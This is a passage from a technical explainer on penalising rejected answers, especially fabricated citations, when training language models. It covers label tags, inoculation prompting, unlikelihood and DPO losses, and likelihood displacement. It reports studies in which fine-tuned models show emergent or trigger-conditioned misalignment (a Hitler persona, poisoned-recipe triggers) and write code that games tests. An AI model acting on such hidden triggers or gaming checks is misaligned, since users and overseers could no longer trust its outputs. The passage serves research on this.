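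### Pairs of labels

In the best-known success with labels, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled good text as well as bad. They scored text automatically during pretraining and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. When they used the model, they supplied the good tag. With this method, which they call conditional training, the rate of undesirable content fell by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts designed to provoke it, and the model still performed well on ordinary tasks. The tags also worked much better than pretraining normally and correcting the model with feedback afterwards.

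The appendix to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes another precaution. In the tests on toxic language and personal information, the researchers set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, so a model that started under the good tag could not switch to the bad one partway through. Enkhbayar's model had no such restriction. It had learned to start with a warning, and most of the fabrications in the example above returned that way.

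Korbak and colleagues also used labels that were easier to teach. Whether a sentence is toxic depends mostly on its words, but the wording of a reference doesn't determine whether the paper exists.

The timing of the tags may matter too. Korbak and colleagues used them throughout pretraining. When they instead introduced them during fine-tuning, the model's behaviour and abilities both got worse over the first 100 million tokens. Ten thousand rejected answers of 500 tokens each total only 5 million tokens, so a developer with a collection that size might do better to write the label in ordinary words the model already knows than to add new tags.

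Some developers label whole attempts at a task. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes earlier work on agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) in which Wang and others added a negative label to the prompts of failed demonstrations. Yang and colleagues say this kind of label is meant to help the model distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Because the label comes before the attempt, a developer can ask for a successful attempt when using the agent.

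Labeling good and bad examples doesn't always make the bad ones useful. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports that a model trained on both successful and failed chat sessions did worse than one trained only on the successful ones. In early experiments, conditioning the model on a success or failure label did about as well as training on both kinds without the label. The paper suggests that learning both to generate sessions and to rate them may be too much for one model. A label for a whole session may also give the model little information about what to write at the start. A label for a whole sourced answer has a similar weakness.

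Labels can also affect how much a model relies on particular training text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that matched made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with a random string that marked its source. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two tags, but without any matching questions and answers. Afterwards, the model made more use of the new statements tagged as coming from the reliable source. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned this difference from how well each tag's earlier statements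 matched the questions and answers.

The difference was small, though it grew with the size of the model and with how consistently each tag matched the reliability of its statements, so a checker that mislabels many sources would weaken it. The effect was also weaker or absent when the tag came at the end of the statement. In one test, the model relied more on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

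During training, the model learned to predict both kinds of statement about equally well, but the tag changed how it used them when answering other questions. That is closer to what a model needs for weak sources, which it should rely on less without forgetting that they exist. These tags marked the sources of training text, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would choose better sources to cite.

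### Asking for the bad behaviour

Another approach, inoculation prompting, replaces the warning with a request for the bad behaviour. The developer includes this request in the training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. For rejected answers, the request might be "Answer the question and invent the references."

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on answers written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. After training, without that instruction, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

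Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The arithmetic of imitation training supports this, because the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the first word of an invented title has probability 0.2 under a normal prompt and 0.9 with the instruction, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.1. An instruction that doesn't bring out the behaviour should therefore give no protection. Tan and colleagues found this with insecure code. Prompts that described malice or subtle errors sharply reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar-looking prompt that mentioned no fault did not.

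"DO NOT USE" is a much less direct request for flawed code. It may even make the flawed code more surprising to the model, at least at first, in which case training would push the model harder toward writing it. Enkhbayar also put the warning in the text that the model learned to write, whereas Tan and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt, where OpenAI's service calculates no loss.

However, their inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, even though the broad misalignment had mostly gone. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", described the broad problem and not the specific habit in the training data. With rejected answers, that habit is fabrication, so a developer would need an instruction that asks for fabrication, as the instruction about Spanish asked for Spanish.

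Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studies one such habit, writing code that passes the given tests without solving the general problem. Its training prompts ask for that kind of code. The paper proposes trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the behaviour. A developer could choose an instruction for references the same way, by counting how many the model fabricates under each one.

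After inoculation, a model can still misbehave when its prompt contains a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. They then tested it with the same instruction and unrelated questions of the kind used to detect emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself (on-policy training). For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on both the wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without the reasoning.

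Instructions other than the original can also trigger the behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they restored the instruction, the model identified itself as Hitler almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, although results varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back suppressed behaviour more strongly when it puts the network in an internal state closer to the one produced by the training instruction. This similarity in internal state predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts of the prompt and the instruction.

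This is a particular problem for citations, because people often tell models not to make up references. If a developer has trained a model on rejected answers under the instruction "Invent the references", then "Do not invent references" may put the network in a similar state, because the two instructions share most of their words. Developers would need to test whether this brings the fabrications back, and a test using only plain questions would miss it.

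The subject of the question can also act as an accidental label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. If most of a developer's rejected answers cite court cases and most of the accepted ones cite medical papers, a model could learn to fabricate citations when asked about law. To prevent this, the developer would need good and bad examples from the same subjects, so that only the intended label separates them.

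## Training a model to make rejected answers less likely

Unlike training with warning labels, penalty training changes the training objective. Researchers have used several penalties, which differ in how strongly they discourage rejected answers and in whether they also specify what the model should write instead.

### From hostile chatbots to preference pairs

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used penalties to stop small chatbots from producing hostile replies. They wrote a list of 500 sentences such as "you are stupid" and searched for inputs that led the chatbot to give one of them a fairly high probability. When they found such an input, they adjusted the weights to lower log p(y | x), where x is the input and y is the hostile sentence. This is imitation training with the sign reversed. They also had to mix in imitation training on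 normal conversations to preserve the chatbot's other abilities.

For a chatbot trained on telephone conversations, the search succeeded for 27.8% of the listed sentences before the penalties and 3.8% after. He and Glass also tested 500 similar sentences that they had left off the list. The rate for these fell from 27.6% to 13.4%, and to 2.6% when they added 2,000 paraphrases to the list. The penalties therefore also affected unlisted sentences, but these shared many words with the listed ones ("you are broken" and "are you broken"). Two fabricated references on different subjects may share no title words.

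Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, applied a penalty to repetition. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss at position t is

L_UL = −Σ log(1 − p(c | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)), summed over every c in C_t

x₁, …, x_t₋₁ is the text so far, C_t is the set of tokens that the developer wants to discourage at this position, and p is the probability that the model gives to such a token c. If p is 0.9, the loss is 2.3. If p is 0.1, the loss is only 0.1, so a token that is already unlikely attracts little further penalty. Welleck and colleagues multiplied this loss by a constant, α, and added it to the usual imitation loss on good text. They also let the model write continuations and penalised only the tokens that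 belonged to a repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind greatly reduced the repetition.

Neither penalty names a replacement for the unwanted text. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, added one by drawing it from the model's own most probable alternatives. If s⁻ is the model's score for the unwanted token and s⁺ its score for the alternative, the loss is

L_CRINGE = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

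Training therefore pushes the first score down and the second up. Adolphs and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-parameter chatbot responding to toxic messages. A classifier judged 59.4% of its replies safe before training, 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round with the new loss. In a further round, the chatbot also trained on its own replies, which the classifier had sorted as safe or unsafe, and the figure rose to 99.9%. Because the same classifier did the final scoring, that last figure partly measures how well the chatbot had fitted the classifier. An independent safety test also favoured the method.

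Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model can supply reasonable alternatives. A chatbot about to write an insult usually has a polite reply among its next-best options. But when the unwanted token is the first word of an invented title, the next-best option may be the first word of another invented title.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization takes the replacement from the training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of the older reward-based method, which is to earn a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from a frozen copy of the model. The distribution that best meets this goal takes each answer's probability under the frozen copy, multiplies it by exp(r / β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant β sets how costly it is to move away from the copy. Solving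 for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, and Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. For a preference pair with accepted answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

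The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a rater would prefer y⁺. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. At the start, π and π_ref are identical, so σ is 0.5 for every pair, however likely the model was to write the rejected answer.

Each training step raises log π(y⁺ | x) and lowers log π(y⁻ | x), with both gradients weighted by β · σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)). This weight shrinks as r(x, y⁺) rises relative to r(x, y⁻). If training has doubled the accepted answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the σ term has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 with β = 1, but only to 0.47 with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

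The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so it can fall even while the accepted answer becomes less likely. This side effect is called likelihood displacement.

### Where the lost probability goes

Softmax gives answer i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_i is the answer's score, or logit, and the sum runs over all answers. To see how a penalty on answer A works, take the derivatives of p_A. Raising A's own logit raises p_A at the rate p_A(1 − p_A). Raising the logit of another answer i lowers p_A at the rate p_A · p_i. A training step of size η that reduces p_A therefore changes the logits by

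Δz_A = −η · p_A · (1 − p_A)

Δz_i = +η · p_A · p_i, for every other answer i

Zhu and colleagues derive this result for single tokens, but it also roughly describes the four-answer example if we treat each answer as one token. With η = 2, A's logit falls by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The logits of B and the real reference each rise by 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and that of abstention rises by 0.1. For comparison, the last column shows a DPO-style step with the real reference as the accepted answer and A as the rejected one. On single tokens, such a step changes only those two logits. We chose its size to lower A's logit by the same 0.5, which raises the real reference's logit by 0.5.

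| Answer | Before | After a penalty on A | After a step on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference A | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Fabricated reference B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| A real reference | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Abstention | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| All fabrications | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The probability of A falls by a third, but the total probability of fabrication falls only from 0.70 to 0.61, because B and the real reference both become 35% more likely. Abstention, which started out less likely than either, becomes 22% more likely.

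Suppose the third answer is also fabricated and the model knows no real reference on the subject. The arithmetic is the same, and the probability of fabrication falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

On-policy training would soon penalise B too. With only these few answers, it would eventually penalise every fabrication. In practice, there are far more possible invented references than anyone could sample and penalise individually, so the outcome depends on how much penalising one also makes similar text less likely.

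This example is simpler than real training, where an answer has hundreds of tokens, each with its own softmax, and each update changes shared weights rather than separate logits. The choice of formula also matters more than the example suggests. The penalties described so far that use only a rejected answer all move the logits in the same proportions, but with different strengths. The table gives the size of the push on an unwanted token's own logit, before multiplying by the step size.

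| Quantity that training lowers | Token at p = 0.01 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, as in the derivation above | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| log p, as in He and Glass | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| −log(1 − p), the unlikelihood loss | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on confident mistakes, whereas a penalty on log p pushes hardest on text the model was very unlikely to write, which causes other problems. The log p penalty pushes only weakly near p = 0.99. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it protects ordinary grammar that happens to appear in a wrong answer, but it also protects much of a fabricated reference. Once the model has written the first half of a title, the second half may be almost certain, so the penalty will fall mainly on the opening words and the first surname, where the model had real alternatives.

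Zhu and colleagues' training code differs slightly from their derivation. It divides each token's probability by its value before the update, so at the first update the gradient is the same as for log p. On-policy sampling offsets the effect of this division on average, because the model rarely samples a rare answer and so is rarely penalized for it.

### Penalties alone on mathematics

Zhu and colleagues ran their penalty-only experiment on two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. They trained one version of each model only on its wrong solutions, another only on its right ones, and two more on both, using the standard methods PPO and GRPO.

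They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems, the results in percent were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
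| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of full strength | 76.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

When the model had many attempts at each problem, training with penalties alone did slightly better than PPO. Rewarding only correct solutions improved the model's first attempt but made it favor a few familiar solutions, so it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training.

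Before training, the model could already solve 96.9% of the problems within 256 attempts. Penalties left that figure unchanged but changed how often the model's first attempt was correct. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows rather than teach it new behaviour.

The harder tests gave similar results. On AIME 2025, penalties alone raised Pass@1 from 6.1% to 10.0% and Pass@256 from 46.7% to 53.3%. GRPO's Pass@256 was 50.0%, a difference of only one problem because AIME 2025 has 30 problems. On AMC23, another competition, penalties raised Pass@1 from 41.0% to 60.9%, just under PPO's 62.0%.

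The results for Qwen3-4B support the point about existing knowledge more directly. In its "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length and solves 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0%, nearly matching what it could already do in thinking mode. Training only on right solutions brought no improvement.

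Penalty-only training worked at first, but after hundreds of training steps it began to make the model worse. This did not happen when the penalties were mixed with weak rewards.

### When the model has no right answer to fall back on

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the result holds for tasks that a model is bad at. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models nearly always got wrong. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

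| Model and test | Before | Penalties only | Rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On the puzzles, penalties alone achieved nothing, but the models learned the task when training also rewarded their occasional right answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a model finds a right answer in many attempts. Their classification isn't perfect, and it is much easier to dispute than the puzzle results. They count Llama as weak at mathematics, but penalties did slightly better than rewards there.

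Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found mixed results even in mathematics. Penalties alone helped Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a close relative of the model that Zhu and colleagues had used, but less than training on both correct and incorrect solutions. They damaged the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up producing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way each penalty moves probability from the most likely tokens to others. After enough steps, they argue, some of it reaches tokens unrelated to the problem.

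Both situations occur with references. For a famous claim, a model may well produce a real, supporting paper within a few attempts, and penalizing its inventions could then make that paper a more likely answer. For an obscure claim, even 256 attempts may produce only inventions. In mathematics, a model that abandons one wrong approach still has some chance of finding the right one, because it can work out the solution from the problem. But without search, a model that has retained no trace of the right paper can't work out its title, so it can only invent another paper or abstain.

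It would be sensible to measure pass@k before training. A developer could sample many references for each training question and count the questions for which at least one reference is real and supports the claim. Penalty training could plausibly improve sourcing only on those questions.

On the remaining questions, the result depends on the training method. GRPO scores each answer relative to the average for its prompt, so if every sampled answer contains a fabrication, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Penalty-only training would still change the model, but only by shifting probability from one fabrication to others. If the developer counts abstention as acceptable, a model that abstains 10% of the time has a 57% chance of abstaining at least once in eight samples, which GRPO can then reward. The model would learn to abstain more often on that question,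 which is probably the best outcome available, provided that it doesn't also start abstaining on questions it could have answered.

### Which part of the answer was wrong

A single score for a whole answer penalises the sound parts along with the invented reference. Working out which tokens to penalise is called the credit assignment problem.

Averaging over many answers solves part of it. Suppose that every answer has five references, each of which is fabricated with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and that the checker never makes a mistake. It will reject 67% of the answers, and 70% of the references in those rejected answers will be real. The average score that a reference receives then depends on the training signal:

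| Training signal | Average for a real reference | Average for a fabricated one |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on rejected answers only | −0.59 | −1.00 |
| +1 for accepted answers, −1 for rejected ones | −0.18 | −1.00 |
| The same, minus the average score | +0.16 | −0.66 |
| A separate verdict on each reference | +1.00 | −1.00 |

With penalties only, a real reference receives almost 60% of the penalty that a fabricated one does. Training therefore still favors real references over fabricated ones, but it makes both less likely relative to text without references. Adding rewards is not enough to change this, because an answer with five references is more likely to fail than to pass. Subtracting the average score makes the signal for real references positive. Penalty-only training cannot use this correction, because all its scores are −1 and subtracting the average would leave zero. Zhu and colleagues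 switched the correction off for this reason.

The more direct solution is to score smaller pieces of the answer. He and Glass already did this in a crude way. Their penalties were making common words such as "you" and "are" less likely even in normal conversation, because those words appeared in so many of the hostile sentences. They therefore exempted a short list of frequent words, so that a penalty on "i hate you" would affect only "hate". Welleck and colleagues penalized only repeated sequences. Both methods relied on faults that a program could locate in the text.

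Tang and colleagues also adjusted the training signal for each token, but based on the model's confidence rather than the location of the error. Early in training, they gave extra weight to high-probability tokens in wrong solutions and to low-probability tokens in right ones, then gradually removed the extra weight. Performance collapsed if the extra weight was kept for too long. The weighting keeps the model's answers varied, which is useful in mathematics, but it would not direct a penalty at the one invented reference in a list of five.

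A citation checker can supply the missing information because it examines references one at a time. A program can mark the tokens of each reference that fails and penalise only those tokens. None of the methods above was designed for citations, so the details are open. It makes sense to exempt stock material, such as brackets, "et al." and the word "Journal", which is equally common in real references. Penalising it would discourage the whole format, much as the early penalties on "you" discouraged an ordinary word.

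If the penalty covers only the reference, the model can avoid it by making the same claim without a source. Penalizing the whole sentence also makes the claim less likely, which is appropriate when the model invented both the claim and its source, but not when the claim is true and needed a better source.

Citations that don't support their claims and weak sources are harder to handle this way, because a penalty on the reference can spread to answers where the same source is appropriate. A preference pair would isolate the fault better if both answers made the same claim but only the preferred one cited a source that supports it. Adding a second pair, in which the penalised paper is the right one to cite, would be better still.

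### Choosing the wrong answers

A developer with a large collection of rejected answers also has to decide which ones to use. Some are easy to spot, such as a reference to "Smith, J., A Study of Medicine". Others are harder to spot because they have a specific title, a suitable journal and authors who work in the field. For the judge that Hamdan and Yuret built, near misses were more useful than random wrong answers.

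*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, a preprint from February 2026, applies the same idea to DPO. Its method trains a separate model to produce convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The paper calls the procedure reverse GRPO, because it turns the usual reward upside down:

- A well-formed solution with a wrong answer earns 1 point, plus bonuses for the quality of its reasoning.
- A well-formed solution with the right answer earns only a small bonus for its reasoning.
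- A badly formed solution loses a point, which stops the generator from being "wrong" merely by leaving out the answer.

Part of the quality bonus comes from a reward model trained to score right solutions above wrong ones. In one example, it gave a convincing wrong solution 3.34, slightly more than the 3.21 it gave a right one, while an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13. The ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while the convincing ones mostly contained false facts, theorems or definitions inside an orderly argument. A fabricated reference in a well-written answer resembles the errors in the convincing solutions.

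The researchers then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reward-based training. The accepted solutions were each model's own right ones, and the rejected solutions were either the convincing kind or ordinary wrong ones. This table shows the change in the average score over seven tests, in percentage points, recalculated from the published scores:

| Model | Ordinary wrong solutions | Convincing wrong solutions |
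|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −4.4 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The paper claims an average improvement of 2.03% over the models' earlier training, but its own table shows gains of only about half a point. (Its averages also divide the sum of seven scores by eight.) Scores on individual tests changed much more, in both directions. On the larger Qwen model, the score on one set of science questions rose by 4.8 points while the score on another fell by 3.5. The comparison between convincing and ordinary wrong solutions is more persuasive. The convincing ones gave better results on all three models, and the ordinary ones made every model worse than it was before.

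Reverse GRPO could in principle produce negative examples for citations. It would reward the generator for references that look right to a judge but match nothing in any index. Pairing each fabricated reference with a real one on the same subject would remove many of the differences in form that let Naser's small classifier identify fabrications from their text alone. The model being trained could then less easily learn to avoid a style of reference, and would have to rely on what it had retained about which papers exist.

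Wrong citations are harder to identify than wrong answers to mathematics problems. A mathematics problem has a known answer, so the generator cannot earn the main reward with a right solution. With citations, the generator could earn it by citing real but obscure works that no index lists. One of the preprint's experiments suggests how much this could harm the trained model. When the researchers stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong, some right solutions could enter the training pairs as rejected ones. DPO on those pairs lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the five mathematics tests from 33.3% to 27.0%.

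## Side effects of penalising rejected answers

Penalty training can make a rejected answer rare and still leave the model with worse answers overall. DPO is prone to this because its loss depends only on the gap between the accepted and the rejected answer. Suppose that both start with a probability of 0.20. The last two columns of this table give the same loss:

| Answer | Before | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
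|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| All other answers | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

In both outcomes the accepted answer ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But in outcome 2 the accepted answer loses half its probability. The pair's combined probability falls from 0.40 to 0.11, and the other 0.29 goes to answers that nobody judged. This does little harm if those answers are other real references, but if they are new inventions, the model fabricates more than before.

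### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several research groups had noticed that DPO often makes accepted answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and named it likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the accepted answers while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the accepted one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a more extreme form in which DPO drives the probabilities of both the accepted and rejected answers toward zero.

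The model usually prefers the accepted answer to the rejected one throughout training, so a developer who checks only this preference will see steady improvement.

Razin and colleagues first produced the effect in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They briefly trained the model to give the accepted word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of words. The table shows the largest drop in the accepted word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

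| Model | Accepted and rejected word | Probability of accepted word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Other forms of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

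When the accepted and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the accepted word, such as the same word in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning, so a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and has a list of the same length for each word in its vocabulary. It scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their inner product. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the accepted word's list minus the rejected word's list, so whatever the two words' lists have in common cancels out.

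Two invented coordinates are enough to show the problem. Let the first measure how strongly a word denies something and the second how ordinary the word is, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 2, as the loss demands, but the main beneficiary is "Yes". (Training also adjusts the words' own lists, which helps "No", so displacement doesn't always happen.)

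### When training for refusals reduced them

The second experiment was closer to real post-training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two answers to every request. A separate judge model marked which answers were refusals, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a reward model ranked them.

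After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on requests held back from training fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between two goals.

The models already refused often, and for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained them to prefer one refusal to another, much like the earlier training to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability that refusals lost went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

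A developer who wants better sourcing could easily build pairs like these. If a model already abstains on most obscure questions, many of its pairs will contain two abstentions, and ranking them by wording could make the model less likely to abstain. Other pairs will contain two fabricated references, one of which the checker missed. Those pairs would be poor training data for sourcing even without displacement.

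### Measuring how alike two answers are

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states at every position in the accepted answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of S⁺. A higher score predicts more displacement. If S⁺ is (3, 4), the second term is 25, and some possible scores are:

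| S⁻ | Relation to S⁺ | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Identical | 0 |
| (4, 3) | Similar | −1 |
| (−4, 3) | Unrelated | −25 |
| (6, 8) | Same direction, twice as long | +25 |

Identical answers score 0 and dissimilar ones usually score lower, but scores can exceed 0, as in the last row. In current models, nearly all pairs of hidden states have positive inner products, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. A one-line abstention paired with a page of invented references could score high because of length alone.

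Researchers tested the CHES score by using it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, and training models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The order of the groups by CHES exactly matched their order by displacement, the drop in the likelihood of accepted answers. In the lowest-scoring groups, the accepted answers became more likely. Two simpler measures failed this test, including edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

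### Pairs that differ only in a reference

Pairs that make the same claim in both answers best isolate an unsupportive citation or a weak source, but they may also be prone to displacement. For example, a developer might take a 300-token answer and replace an invented reference with a real one, changing nothing else.

The two answers contain the same tokens in the same context up to the reference, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel and training changes nothing there. The first token that differs still has the same context in both answers, so the training step raises the score of the chosen answer's token and lowers the score of the rejected answer's token. From the next token on, the contexts differ. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* shows that the upward and downward pushes cancel fully only while the context is shared, so pairing a penalty with a reward does not remove the penalty's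 side effects.

After the reference, the two answers use the same wording again, but in different contexts. Training raises the probability of each word after the real reference and lowers it after the invented one. As with imitation training, each push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability in that context. If the next word has probability 0.95 after the real reference and 0.60 after the invented one, the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.40. If the hidden states in the two contexts overlap heavily, most of the downward push carries over, and the word becomes less likely in the accepted answer too, even though nobody objected to it.

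If the two probabilities were swapped, the word would become more likely instead. This may be common when the developer has pasted a real reference into the model's own answer, because the model wrote the text that follows to fit the invented one. The direction of the change can therefore vary between pairs, and even between words in the same pair.

The evidence on pairs that differ only in a reference is indirect. Such a pair should score close to 0 on CHES, which is near the risky end if length plays no part. But edit distance did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback, so similar wording alone doesn't establish that a pair is at risk. SelfCite, described in the next section, offers a more direct test on near-identical pairs.

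Razin and colleagues show that displacement gets worse when the accepted answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another. Weak sources can create this conflict. If a Reddit thread is a poor source for a claim about dosage but a suitable one for a claim about online discussion, a good training set needs one pair that rejects the thread and another that accepts it. By the same analysis, each pair partly counteracts the other unless the model distinguishes the two prompts well.

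### The squeezing effect

In displacement, the accepted answer loses probability, often to the output that is already most likely. Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025) describes how penalising an already improbable answer concentrates probability on that output and takes it from nearly everything else. They call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely.

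It follows from the softmax arithmetic in the previous section. DPO works with log-probabilities, so its penalty on answer A changes the scores by

Δz_A = −η · (1 − p_A)

Δz_i = +η · p_i, for every other answer i

These are the earlier formulas divided by p_A, so the push does not fade as A becomes rare.

Suppose training has already reduced the probability of fabricated reference A to 0.01, and the model now favours fabricated reference B. A fixed set of rejected answers contains A but not B, so training penalises A again, here with η = 1.

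| Answer | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference B | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.89 |
| A real reference | 0.12 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| Abstention | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0.04 |
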